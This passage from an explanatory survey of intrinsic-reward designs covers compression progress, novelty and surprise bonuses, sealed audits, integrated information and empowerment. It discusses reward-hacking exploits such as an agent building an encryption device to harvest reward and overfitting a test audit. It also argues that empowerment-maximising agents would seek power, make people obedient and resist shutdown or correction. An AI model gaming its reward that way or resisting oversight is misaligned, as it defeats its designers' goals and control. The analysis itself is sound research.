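The discussion also considered a factory in which enslaved people carry out a giant computation by hand. The proposer thought the factory would score badly because its depth would have little to do with humanity in particular, unlike that of a world where everyone made art about the human condition. The critic saw no reason to expect a difference, because the factory looks simple only at a high level of description and the two worlds could be equally deep in terms of basic physics.

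The critic's other objection was an analogy to encryption. If a spy encrypts a deep message with a random key, the result looks deep to allies with the key but like shallow noise to everyone else. Similarly, an AI could hide patterns in human-looking objects that are deep relative to the human record but have nothing to do with human values. The proposer replied that human history, unlike a random key, is itself deep, but agreed that the idea needed a simple worked model and a proof.

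### Rewarding improvement instead

Schmidhuber's alternative is to reward a change in the number of bits and not the number itself. The agent stores everything it has observed and done, and keeps looking for better ways to compress this history. When it finds a better compressor, its reward is the number of bits saved:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the agent's history, and C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs to encode it. The old and new compressors must encode the same history. The agent can add this curiosity reward to an external task reward, so the total reward has the form R = T + λG, where the growth term G is learning progress.

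The New Atlantis (2009) reported on a talk in which Schmidhuber explained the idea with a robot in a dark room. The robot's input is perfectly compressible, but it is boring because it never changes. White noise is boring because it changes constantly with no pattern to compress. Suppose an agent records 1,000 bits a minute. If it watches static on a screen, the old compressor and every new one need 1,000 bits for each minute, so the reward is zero. If it watches a pendulum, the compressor might need 600 bits a minute at first and 50 once it captures the rhythm. The agent then receives a reward of 550 for each recorded minute, after which the pendulum is boring too.

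Pure noise yields no reward only if C includes the size of the compressor. Otherwise the compressor could store a copy of the noise and appear to need no further bits to encode it. Schmidhuber's measure prevents this by counting the length of the whole program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that learning progress, a closely related measure based on how much a model's predictions improve, usually leaves out the model's size.

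Schmidhuber uses compression progress to explain science, art, music and jokes. A physicist who discovers the law of gravity can describe many falling apples in a few symbols, and a listener enjoys an unfamiliar song that has a pattern they can learn. The reporter at the talk objected that much creativity is the opposite of simplifying. People admire a Jackson Pollock painting for the painting itself, even if a simple equation underlies it. This objection matters more if a designer wants the reward to capture what is good about art than if the designer only wants the agent to explore, which is the use Schmidhuber's paper mostly argues for. The paper presents curiosity as a general aid for agents with limited computing power and rare external rewards, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

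### Yudkowsky's encryption device

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, was at the same conference and offered a counterexample after the talk. He retells it in *AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) transcript of a talk he gave in 2016. An agent whose goal is to compress its data better could do science, but it could also build a device that encrypts a long row of ones with a secret key and then reveals the key. The encrypted stream looks random until the key is revealed, and then the agent can describe it as just a row of ones.

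Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain has room to store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, or 8.6 billion bits a day. If an agent records at that rate, a device could fill a day of its input with encrypted data and then reveal the 256-bit key. The agent could then replace the 8.6 billion bits with the key and a short decryption program. It couldn't find the key earlier by guessing, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Over its lifetime, an agent can't save more bits than it records, and the device lets it save nearly all of them, so it is hard to see how science could save more.

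Some versions of this trick fail because both compressors must work on the same history, which includes the key once it arrives. If the old compressor already has a routine that looks for keys in the data and tries them, it shrinks the stream as well as any new compressor, so the reward is zero. Such an agent would earn a reward for learning the routine but nothing for later keys. However, if the compressor is a neural network that has to absorb each new key into its parameters, the old network fails on every new stream and the retrained one succeeds, so the agent earns a reward each time. Even an agent with the general routine could keep earning rewards by building devices that need a different routine every day.

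So the counterexample works against both the principle and many implementations of it. It depends on limited computing power, since an agent with unlimited power would try every key and the stream would never look random. But Schmidhuber's reward also depends on limited computing power, because a perfect compressor has nothing to improve. The device is also hard to dismiss as cheating under Schmidhuber's theory, in which artists are explicitly rewarded for creating data with new regularities.

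The counterexample is less of a problem for the use Schmidhuber's paper describes. Yudkowsky treats compression progress as the agent's entire goal, but Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by others. If the task reward is large enough, the agent will do the task instead of building the device. The risk is greatest when task rewards are rare, which is also when designers most want a curiosity reward.

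The exploit works because the agent loses no reward when the number of bits it needs for its history rises. The device's 8.6 billion random-looking bits raise that number by 8.6 billion, and when the number falls again, the agent is rewarded for the whole decrease. A designer could subtract reward for the rise, but then every new observation would reduce the agent's reward, and it would do best to stay in the dark room.

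Herrmann and Schmidhuber have since studied how an agent could predict which data are worth studying further. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how data arise, the chance of another drop in description length falls exponentially with the gap since the last one, and they found the same trend in three simple computing systems. An agent that followed this rule would soon give up on an encrypted stream, but one that had built the device itself would know that the key was coming.

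### The noisy TV and the Pokémon agent

Schmidhuber's first curiosity method, from 1990, was simpler. It rewarded the agent for its prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a model with large errors would improve. The 1991 follow-up rewarded improvement in prediction instead, because an agent rewarded for errors will seek out whatever it can never predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, since such an agent could watch television static forever.

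Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, split the reward for surprise into two parts. For an ideal learner,

expected surprise = information gained about the environment + remaining randomness

Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent doesn't know which. The first flip carries one bit of surprise, all of it information, and later flips carry none. A coin the agent already knows to be fair carries one bit of surprise on every flip but no information. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore ends up flipping the fair coin, which stays random however much the agent learns.

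Dharna and colleagues report that Peter Whidden encountered a version of this while training an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. The game is very long, and an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything important, so Whidden rewarded it for seeing new screens. The program kept a collection of shrunken screen images. At each step, it compared the current screen with the collection, and if there was no close match, it rewarded the agent and added the screen.

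At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town, which had animated water and flowers and people walking about. These moved independently, so their combinations kept producing screens that the program counted as new. Ten objects with four animation frames each, for example, can produce more than a million combinations. The agent could get reward much more easily by watching this area than by walking to the next town.

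Whidden fixed the problem by raising the novelty threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues note that the problem required the combination of a novelty reward, random animation and an agent that saw raw pixels. An agent that saw only labels such as "flowers" and "water" would have avoided it, but might have found another endless source of novelty in what it could see. Whidden could find the cause by watching the agent, which Dharna and colleagues expect to become harder as agents take on more complex problems.

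*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent that Whidden also worked on. It got through two cities and a maze-like cave, beat the first gym leader and reached Cerulean City. The experiments still exposed weaknesses in the shaping rewards.

An agent rewarded for learning progress would stop getting reward from the flowers once its model stopped improving. But measuring learning progress takes much more computation than measuring novelty or surprise, because a program usually has to retrain the agent's model during the episode and test it before and after. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid the retraining by using a sequence model that learns from the text or data in its input, as large language models do. They proved that no reward based on a finite number of such a model's predictions equals the information gain in every environment.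 They did better in settings where the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, such as choosing which of several separate experiments to run next.

### Forgetting and relearning

An agent rewarded for learning can also earn reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. Suppose its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, alternates between 5 and 3. If the designer rewards improvements and ignores setbacks, the agent earns 2 each time its loss falls. After a thousand falls it has earned 2,000, but it predicts no better than it did after the first.

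The simplest solution is to subtract reward when the loss rises. The agent then gains 2 each time its loss falls from 5 to 3 and loses 2 each time it rises back to 5, so repeating the cycle adds nothing to its total. Discounting doesn't make the cycle worthwhile again, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the agent loses 2 by forgetting and regains only 1.98 by relearning on the next step. A designer could also reward only new record lows, which would give the agent 2 for the first fall and nothing for repeating it. But then the agent could forget everything it had learned without losing any reward.

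In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested both kinds of reward on a model that cycled between states in this way. When the reward ignored setbacks, the model collected an average of 1.42 while its predictions got slightly worse. When the reward subtracted setbacks, the model's total was −0.07, equal to the actual change in the quality of its predictions.

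### Testing progress on a sealed audit

Subtracting setbacks isn't enough if the agent can choose the data that the designer uses to measure its progress. Mittal and Gupta therefore measure it on a *sealed audit*, a fixed set of test data that the agent can't choose, change or train on. If θₜ is the agent's model after step t and E(θₜ) is its average loss on the audit, the reward is

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

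The total after T steps is then

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

because every loss in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Potential-based shaping, a standard way to add rewards without changing the best policy, relies on a similar cancellation. The agent can't earn more in total than its predictions have really improved on the audit, however it behaves along the way. Mittal and Gupta have checked the core of the mathematics with the proof checker Lean.

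Noise in the audit also can't produce reward indefinitely. Suppose the audit includes fair coin flips and the model starts out 90 percent sure of heads. Its average loss is about 1.74 bits per flip, and the lowest possible is 1 bit. The agent can therefore get a reward of at most 0.74 from the coin, by learning that it is fair. Yudkowsky's device would produce no reward unless the audit included its encrypted streams, because learning their keys doesn't help the agent predict anything else.

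In practice, the audit is a finite sample, and a model can do better on the sample than on new data of the same kind. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two average losses for any model the agent might reach. The total reward then exceeds the real improvement by at most 2Δ, one Δ for the first model and one for the last. The number of training steps doesn't matter. For n test examples, N possible models and losses between 0 and R, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

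Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With Mittal and Gupta's maximum loss of 4.6, a thousand possible models and 512 examples, 2Δ is about 0.94 at 95 percent confidence. Four times as many examples would halve it. But a neural network has far more than a thousand possible states. A designer would need about 12 billion examples to reduce Δ to 0.1 if every setting of a network with a million 16-bit parameters were counted. This estimate is pessimistic, because training reaches only a small fraction of those settings. Still, Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the guarantee becomes meaningless if the model is large enough to memorise the audit.

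In the experiments, when one of the conditions failed, measured progress greatly exceeded real improvement. A model trained directly on an audit of 24 examples appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on fresh data. Progress measured on data that the agent had selected for itself totaled about 30, while the real improvement on the sealed audit was about 0.7.

An agent can overfit an audit that it never sees by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise its score. In one test, an attacker queried an audit of 200 examples 8,000 times. Its apparent progress exceeded its real progress by 3.24, about twice the margin of 1.64 that the theory allows. The gap always exceeded the margin on audits of up to 800 examples and never did on audits of 3,200 or more. The attack also failed when the researchers rounded the scores, released a score only once or tested each change on a fresh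 subset of the examples.

Another experiment tested whether the reward helps a model learn. A program chose which of 32 families of visual puzzles to train the model on next, and eight of the families were pure noise. When the reward was prediction error, half of the training went to noise. When the reward was progress on the sealed audit, 22 percent did. The model's final accuracy was 38.7 percent with the progress reward, 33.8 percent with prediction error, and 39.1 percent when the program was given the families to avoid.

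That result is clearly better than prediction error's, but when families were chosen at random, only 25 percent of training went to noise and accuracy reached 37.6 percent. A rival curiosity method devoted just 18 percent of training to noise but was less accurate than random choice. Mittal and Gupta describe their lead in accuracy as narrow. The experiment supports their reward more as a defence against cheating than as a way to learn faster.

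The reward also measures something narrower than ability, since a model can earn real audit progress by becoming less overconfident without changing any of its answers. Mittal and Gupta add that their guarantee doesn't show that the audit covers everything a developer cares about, or that the agent is safe. The guarantee also depends on the agent being unable to tamper with the audit. An agent that could reprogram its own reward signal, like the one with the delusion box, could earn the reward without improving its predictions.

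A sealed audit also gives up part of what Schmidhuber wanted. The designer has to decide in advance what is worth learning about, so an agent earns nothing for discovering something outside the audit. The reward for learning runs out, too. If the loss starts at 5 and can't fall below 1, the agent can earn at most 4 from learning in its lifetime, or 4λ after weighting. This limit is useful for a growth term because any task worth more than 4λ is still worth doing, even if it means giving up all further learning. But to keep an agent curious, the designer would have to keep writing new audits, and each one would give the agent another chance to earn reward.

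## Rewarding a network for how connected it is

A brain's abilities depend on how its neurons connect, so a designer might reward an artificial network for being well connected and hope that this makes it more capable. As with complexity, the designer has to pick a formula for measuring this, and different formulas favour very different networks.

### Counting links and measuring distances

The simplest formula is link density, the number of links divided by the number the network could have. Sixteen nodes can have at most 120 links, so a network with 30 of them has a density of 0.25. Density is highest when every node connects to every other. A designer who wants a sparse network can reward low density instead, and then a network with no links scores best.

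A graph's diameter is the number of links on the shortest route between its two most distant nodes. Sixteen nodes in a single chain have a diameter of 15 but only 15 of the 120 possible links. If every node connects to every other, density is at its highest, but the diameter is 1, the lowest possible and therefore the worst score. Neither density nor diameter depends on whether the links carry anything useful.

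### Evolving controllers with a bonus for connectivity

Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Neuro-Correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, tested whether such rewards help a network get better at a task. They used a genetic algorithm, which copies the fitter members of a population more often and adds random mutations. The population was 100 controllers, each a small network of logic gates with a genome listing its gates and links.

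In one task, large and small blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, towards a controller that had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It had only four sensors, so it had to compare their current readings with earlier ones. In the other task, the controller had to produce a sequence of zeros and ones that a compression program could not shorten much.

The researchers tried eight growth terms: link density, sparseness, diameter, genome length, two forms of predictive information, a simplified version of integrated information, and a measure of what the controller knows about its surroundings. They multiplied the task score by the bonus instead of adding the two:

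fitness = 1.1^α × (1 + κ/κ_max)

Here α is performance on the task, κ is the controller's value on the measure, and κ_max is the highest possible value. The bonus can at most double a controller's fitness. In the block task, α is the number of blocks handled correctly out of 80. Getting seven or eight more blocks right also doubles fitness. A controller with a perfect connectivity score that gets half the blocks right has a fitness of about 90, while one that gets them all right with no bonus has about 2,050. The formula limits how much task performance a controller can give up for connectivity and still gain fitness.

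The reported results changed between versions. The 2015 preprint of the paper listed five of the eight measures as helpful in block-catching, but its results and conclusions contradicted each other on whether dense or sparse networks did better. Schossau (2017), in *Evolution of Decision-Making Systems*, gives revised results from 128 runs of 10,000 generations for each measure. Only three measures helped: link density, diameter and the simplified integrated information. Density had the clearest effect in block-catching (p < 0.0001), while the other two were significant at p < 0.05. The same three helped in the random-number task. The text gives these significance levels but not the size of the gains.

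Rewarding sparseness made the block-catchers significantly worse, and so did rewarding predictive information between successive sensor readings. Schossau suggests that sparseness may have hurt because the controllers start small and have to grow to fit the problem. Other researchers have found that penalizing a network for its connections makes it more modular and adaptable, so whether to reward or penalize connections seems to depend on the task and the starting point.

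Genome length had no significant effect. A genome can get longer through added stretches that encode no gates, in the same way that the cleaning robot could clip on empty casings.

Schossau also ran the experiment with the task score removed, so that only the measure affected selection. Each measure rose, as expected, but performance in the random-number task hardly changed, except for a very small effect from integrated information. Rewarding connectivity helped when selection also rewarded the task, but did little for performance on its own.

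R measures the information that a controller's internal state carries about the world beyond what its sensors currently show. Rewarding R did not help significantly in Schossau's runs. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*, rewarded it alongside block-catching in 800 runs and found a clear improvement. Controllers evolved with this bonus were no less robust to noisy sensors, and did about as well when they had far fewer training examples. R is harder to inflate than link density because the controller has to store information about the block, though it can do so and still fail to act on that information. Computing R also requires access to the true state of the world, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

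### Predictive information and the robot in a trap

Predictive information measures connection over time, between one sensor reading and the next. Rewarding robots for predictive information can speed up learning considerably, as it did in the hardest task that Zahedi and colleagues set.

A simulated six-legged robot started in the middle of a walled arena and earned task reward only for the distance it got beyond the walls. Its controller had 156 adjustable values and no built-in knowledge of how to coordinate legs. The growth term had a weight of 1 percent relative to the highest possible task reward. With no walls, robots needed about 500 rounds of training to learn to get 5 metres away without the growth term, and 250 with it. The figures were 1,100 and 350 with walls 10 centimetres high, and 5,000 and 1,000 with walls of 20 centimetres, nearly half the length of the robot's lower leg.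 At every wall height, robots with the growth term learned faster but ended up no better than robots trained on the task alone.

Zahedi and colleagues also tried rewarding the robots for entropy alone, without the part of the measure that favours predictable movement. In the trap, this worked as well as predictive information, and on the cart and pole it worked better. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from keeping the robot moving until it found the task reward by chance. They argue that the cart's movements are already completely regular, so rewarding predictability only reduced exploration.

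They had kept the weight constant because they wanted a drive that would produce new behaviour indefinitely. After seeing the results, they recommended reducing the weight over time. They also suggested multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them. Schossau, Adami and Hintze tried this, but predictive information still made block-catching worse. Schossau attributes this to predictive information rewarding controllers for reacting directly to their sensors, while the task requires memory.

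### Computing Φ for four switches

A robot can have high predictive information even if its parts never interact, as long as each part is predictable by itself. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), is meant to exclude such cases. It comes from integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that a system is conscious to the degree that its Φ is high.

There are several definitions. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, compare four measures based on three versions of the theory. A fairly simple one appears in Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, a 2014 blog post by a theoretical computer scientist. First cut the system into two parts, A and B. Then set everything in A at random, hold B at its current state, and measure the entropy of B's next state.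 This gives the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B). Do the same in the other direction and add the two:

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The next step is to repeat this for every possible cut and find the one where the least information crosses relative to the size of the smaller part. Φ is the total for that cut.

Suppose four on-off switches are arranged in a ring. At each tick, every switch copies the one before it, and switch 1 copies switch 4. The ring is divided into two halves, with switches 1 and 2 in one and switches 3 and 4 in the other. If coin flips set switches 1 and 2, the next state of switch 3 is uncertain by one bit, because it copies switch 2. Switch 4 adds nothing, because it copies switch 3, which hasn't changed. If coin flips set switches 3 and 4 instead, only switch 1 is uncertain, again by one bit, so the total for both directions is 2 bits.

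Four switches can be cut in two in seven ways:

| Cut | Number of such cuts | Total information across it | Divided by the size of the smaller part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch from the other three | 4 | 2 bits | 2 |
| Two neighbours from the other two | 2 | 2 bits | 1 |
| Switches 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 | 1 | 4 bits | 2 |

The weakest cut separates two neighbours from the other two, so Φ is 2 bits. If the switches instead formed two pairs, with each switch copying only its partner, a cut between the pairs would break no links and Φ would be zero.

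More links don't always mean a higher Φ. Suppose each of the four switches connects to all four, and turns on only if all of them are on. Link density is then at its maximum, but Φ is zero if all the switches are currently off. Randomising one side changes nothing on the other, because the switches still held off keep every switch off.

The number of cuts roughly doubles with each added node, and 20 nodes already have more than half a million. Schossau reports that computing Φ exactly is cumbersome for 16 neurons and practically impossible for more than 24. The evolution experiments therefore used a substitute that considers only one way of dividing the network, in which every node is a separate part:

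Φ_atomic = Σ H(Xᵢ | Xᵢ′) − H(X | X′)

X is the current state of the whole network, and X′ is its next state. Xᵢ and Xᵢ′ are the current and next states of a single node, i. H is the uncertainty about the earlier state that remains after seeing the later one.

The substitute, Φ_atomic, is much easier to maximise in a useless way than exact Φ, because a network could get the maximum reward by passing random bits around a ring. If all states of a ring of 100 copying switches are equally likely, Φ_atomic is 100 bits, the highest value possible for 100 switches, because the ring's next state reveals its whole earlier state even though no single switch's next state reveals anything about its own. Exact Φ for the same ring is only 2 bits, because cutting a ring in half breaks two links however long it is.

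Φ often rises as agents improve, even when nobody rewards it. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues found this in simulated animals in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011). Langer and colleagues trained simple agents to drive around a racetrack without touching the walls. As the agents got better at predicting their observations, some of the Φ measures tended to rise, weakly in some cases and more strongly in agents with larger internal models.

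Rewarding integrated information (Φ) would not necessarily produce better agents. Schossau cites evidence suggesting that an agent needs a minimum amount of it to reach a given level of performance. An agent can have far more than that minimum and still perform badly.

### Aaronson's counterexample and Tononi's reply

Aaronson's post describes a system that stores a list of n numbers and repeatedly multiplies the list by a fixed matrix. After each multiplication, the system replaces every number with its remainder after division by a prime p. For example, if the list is a and b, the new values are the remainders of a + b and a + 2b.

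To calculate Φ, we cut this system between its two numbers. If a is random and b is fixed, a + 2b is equally likely to take any of p values, so its entropy is log₂ p. The same holds in the other direction, so Φ is 2 log₂ p. Φ is about 20 bits when the prime p is near a thousand and about 40 bits when it is near a million, though the system still only does two additions. A system rewarded for Φ could earn more reward just by using longer numbers.

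For longer lists, Aaronson chose a matrix that sends as much information as possible across every cut. All the cuts then tied for weakest, and the definition didn't say which to use. He solved this by making half of the outputs duplicates of the other half. Φ then became (n/2) log₂ p, half of all the information in the system. Aaronson found it ironic that he had to make the system less integrated to guarantee a large Φ. With n around 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain. The same kind of calculation protects data on CDs and DVDs from scratches.

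A real machine would carry out this calculation through many small components, each connected to only a few others, but a network this sparse can still have a high Φ. Aaronson gives the example of expander graphs, networks in which each node has only a few links but any cut into two large parts breaks many of them. Simple gates wired this way can have a Φ that grows in proportion to their number. Aaronson accepts that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness, but concludes that it can't be sufficient.

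Tononi sent a 14-page reply, subtitled "the conscious grid". According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi restated the argument clearly and accepted that a large enough network of simple gates in an expander graph is conscious, as is a flat square grid of such gates. Cutting a grid of 10,000 gates in half breaks about 100 links, so Φ grows only with the square root of the number of gates, but it has no upper limit. Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that, under the theory, a simple grid with ten times the Φ of your brain has ten times as much consciousness as you.

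Tononi held that intuitions about the grid shouldn't count against the theory. Aaronson objects in a follow-up post, *Integrated Information Theory*, that Tononi relied on intuition where it helped the theory. Tononi counted it in the theory's favour that it gives a low Φ to the cerebellum, a part of the brain most people assume is not conscious.

Who is right doesn't matter to a designer who wants a useful system, because a grid would catch no more blocks if it were conscious. An agent with a large enough reward for Φ that was able to build hardware would do best to use its resources to build grids or expanders.

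The dispute does matter to someone who values consciousness for its own sake. If Aaronson is right, Φ is a very poor proxy for consciousness, and maximising it could produce enormous numbers of gates with no experience. If Tononi is right, those gates would be conscious, which is what the designer asked for, but a designer who would be horrified by a universe full of grids of gates still shouldn't use Φ as an objective.

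### Training language models on integrated information

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for a score based on integrated information theory. They don't claim that the models became conscious, and they note that the theory's supporters think current AI systems lack the causal structure that consciousness requires.

They calculate the score from the text a model produces. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one internally as a long list of numbers. The calculation has five steps:

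1. Adjust each output token's list of numbers to take account of the prompt.
2. Compress each list to a few numbers, using a standard method that keeps the directions in which the tokens differ most.
3. Replace each number with 1 if it is above the average and 0 if it isn't. With three numbers per token, every token then belongs to one of eight states, such as 101.
4. Count how often each state follows each other state. An answer of 200 tokens gives 199 transitions. These counts become a table of probabilities.
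5. Use the table to compute a score for each token, add up the scores, and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1.

The model also gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the final reward is the sum of the two.

None of these steps measures how the model's parts connect. The calculation uses the three numbers as "units" and links them all by assumption. Aaronson's version of Φ requires setting one part of the system at random and seeing how the rest responds, but the table records only which kinds of token tended to follow which. A human-written answer put through the same steps would also get a score. The reward therefore measures how regular the text is, as the model represents it, and a high score is not evidence that the network has become more integrated.

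Akbari and colleagues first tried scoring each token by Φ. The computation needed to calculate Φ rises so steeply with the number of units that they could use no more than three. They trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on school maths problems, using five versions of the Φ reward. Accuracy was about the same as with the accuracy reward alone. Most versions shortened the answers, but training on accuracy alone shortened them more.

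They then replaced Φ with a cheaper quantity called intrinsic information. For a token in state s, the forward part of the score is

P(s′ | s) × log [ P(s′ | s) / P(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state that makes this largest, P(s′ | s) is the probability that s′ follows s, and P(s′) is the average probability that it follows any state. A similar score looks backwards to the state that came before. Suppose there are eight states and each is equally likely on average. If s′ always follows s, the forward score is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it follows half of the time, the score is 1 bit. If s′ follows every state, the score is zero, because knowing the current state doesn't help predict the next one.

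This removes the comparison between the whole and its parts that gave integrated information its name. The formula is also easy to maximize, because a text that kept repeating the eight states in the same order would get the highest possible score for every token, whatever the words were. The models didn't do this, perhaps because the loss in accuracy reward would have outweighed the gain.

Instead, their answers became shorter. In one example, a model trained only on accuracy used 151 tokens to work out how many pets three people had, and one trained with the new reward reached the same answer in 42. Akbari and colleagues suggest that text is less redundant when each token depends more tightly on its neighbours.

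In the preliminary experiments, the model may have raised its score just by writing less. In a small sample, many states occur only once or twice, so they appear to have a fixed successor even if the text isn't really regular. When the researchers built a separate table from each answer, answers became about 60 percent shorter and accuracy fell by nine points, to 71 percent. When they built one table from all the answers to the same question, answers became about 30 percent shorter and accuracy stayed near 80 percent. When they combined all the answers in a training batch, answers became 5 percent longer. The experiments don't separate the effect of shorter answers from a real gain in regularity.

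The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and combined its answers to each question. It compared the new reward, which used four or five numbers per token, against three alternatives: no further training, training on accuracy alone, and training that rewards the model for being less uncertain about each token. The tests were MATH-500, which resembles the training problems; Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle; and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

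| Training | MATH-500: accuracy (tokens) | Countdown: accuracy (tokens) | GPQA: accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 89 (2,831) | 30 (1,189) | 17 (5,753) |
| Accuracy only | 90 (2,930) | 37 (2,283) | 40 (5,172) |
| Lower uncertainty | 92 (2,889) | 43 (3,123) | 38 (6,142) |
| Accuracy plus intrinsic information, 4 numbers | 89 (2,248) | 35 (1,078) | 23 (3,988) |
| Accuracy plus intrinsic information, 5 numbers | 89 (2,059) | 30 (1,068) | 23 (4,846) |

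The largest reduction in length was 31 percent, on GPQA, compared with the model before training. Akbari and colleagues correctly describe accuracy as comparable to that model's, but training on accuracy alone raised the GPQA score from 17 to 40, while training with the growth term added raised it only to 23. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25. The new reward looks much better on MATH-500, where answers were up to 30 percent shorter than the accuracy-only model's and the score was one point lower.

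The growth term also reduced the benefit of asking a model the same question several times. When the researchers took the most common of five answers, the Countdown score of the model rewarded only for accuracy rose from 37 to 57. The two models with the new reward gained only three or four points. Their outputs had become more predictable, and taking the most common answer helps less when a model keeps making the same mistakes.

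Shorter answers are useful because they take less computation to produce, and the reward requires no extra data or second model. But a designer can also reward brevity directly by subtracting a little from the score for each token. Akbari and colleagues cite several such methods but don't compare theirs with any of them, so it isn't clear whether the calculation based on consciousness theory works better than counting tokens.

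## Rewarding an agent for the options it keeps open

A designer may care more about what a system can do to the world around it than about how its parts connect. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this called empowerment. Roughly, an agent has high empowerment when it could bring about many different futures. They had animals in mind as well as robots. More sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, and more money gives a person more choices. A drive to have more options might therefore help an agent survive whatever its situation.

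### Counting reachable futures

Suppose an agent in state s takes a sequence of n actions, A, and then makes an observation, O. Its empowerment is

E(s) = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

I(A; O) is the formula for predictive information with the agent's actions in place of its current sensor reading. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that the maximum therefore measures potential influence. The agent calculates how it could affect the world without having to take any of those actions.

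If every sequence of actions has one certain result, empowerment is simply log₂ of the number of different results. Take a grid of five squares by five, with walls around it, and an agent that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions:

| Steps ahead | Squares within reach of a corner | Empowerment in the corner | Squares within reach of the centre | Empowerment in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
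| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 3 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |

An agent that looks two steps ahead gains about 1.1 bits by moving from the corner to the centre. If it looks eight steps ahead, it can reach every square from anywhere within those steps, so the reward is the same on every square.

Unreliable control gives an agent less empowerment. A switch that sets a lamp correctly 90 percent of the time gives it 0.53 bits instead of 1. Television static gives it none, because the agent's actions don't affect the static, so empowerment avoids the noisy-TV problem.

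### What the agents learn without a task

Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on AI alignment, collects results from agents rewarded only for some version of empowerment. In simple simulated worlds, some of these agents have moved to the centres of rooms and mazes, used keys, blocked lava and escaped predators. Others have learned to walk, open doors and play games.

An agent rewarded for empowerment can also learn to balance a pole on a cart, although balancing is not part of the reward. An upright pole gives the agent more options than a fallen one, because a small push can send it either way. Unlike predictive information, empowerment can be high while the pole stands still.

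An agent also needs no separate survival bonus, since its empowerment falls to zero when it dies. But Cannell notes that these worlds are simple and that many of the experiments gave the agent a working model of its world. Without such a model, an agent first has to learn what its actions do.

### Options the agent never uses

This reward causes problems when the agent has to give up options to complete a task. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with seven one-way doors, each leading to a room where it can't do anything further. It has eight options, since it can stay or go through any door, so it has 3 bits of empowerment in the corridor and none in a room. One of the rooms contains a task worth 50.

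If the agent earns λ per bit on every step and discounts with γ = 0.99, staying in the corridor forever is worth 300λ, so it enters the room to do the task only if λ is below about 0.17. A survival bonus wouldn't keep it out if it could keep running inside the room. Rewarding empowerment discourages even harmless irreversible choices, and most useful work involves some choices that can't be reversed.

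The agent also gains by controlling more of the world. Each independent switch it can set adds at most 1 bit to its empowerment, and a person who will carry out any of eight orders adds at most 3 bits. A person who ignores its orders adds nothing, so the agent has a reason to make people obedient. Cannell expects agents that maximise their own empowerment to seek wealth, status and power, because agents in a society exert much of their influence through others.

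With five actions to choose from at each of three steps, the agent has only 125 possible sequences, so its empowerment can't exceed log₂ 125, or about 7 bits. It reaches this limit if every sequence leaves a different trace. A recorder that logs the agent's actions is an easy way to achieve this, but it doesn't make the agent any more useful.

Cannell gives two similar examples, a command that echoes whatever the agent types and a mirror that shows its movements. The proposed solution is to measure the agent's effect on the state of the world instead of on its own observations. But the recorder's log is part of the world too, so the agent's effect on it would still count. An agent with a recorder might leave people alone, as long as nobody tried to switch it off. To earn more reward, it would have to look further ahead or acquire more ways of acting, such as extra robot bodies.

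Rewarding an agent for empowerment may also make it less open to human correction. According to Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), Abel has proved that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is how much its observations can influence what it does. An agent with as much influence as possible over the world therefore has to give up some openness to influence from it, and human correction is one form of that influence.

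### Cannell's argument and the replies

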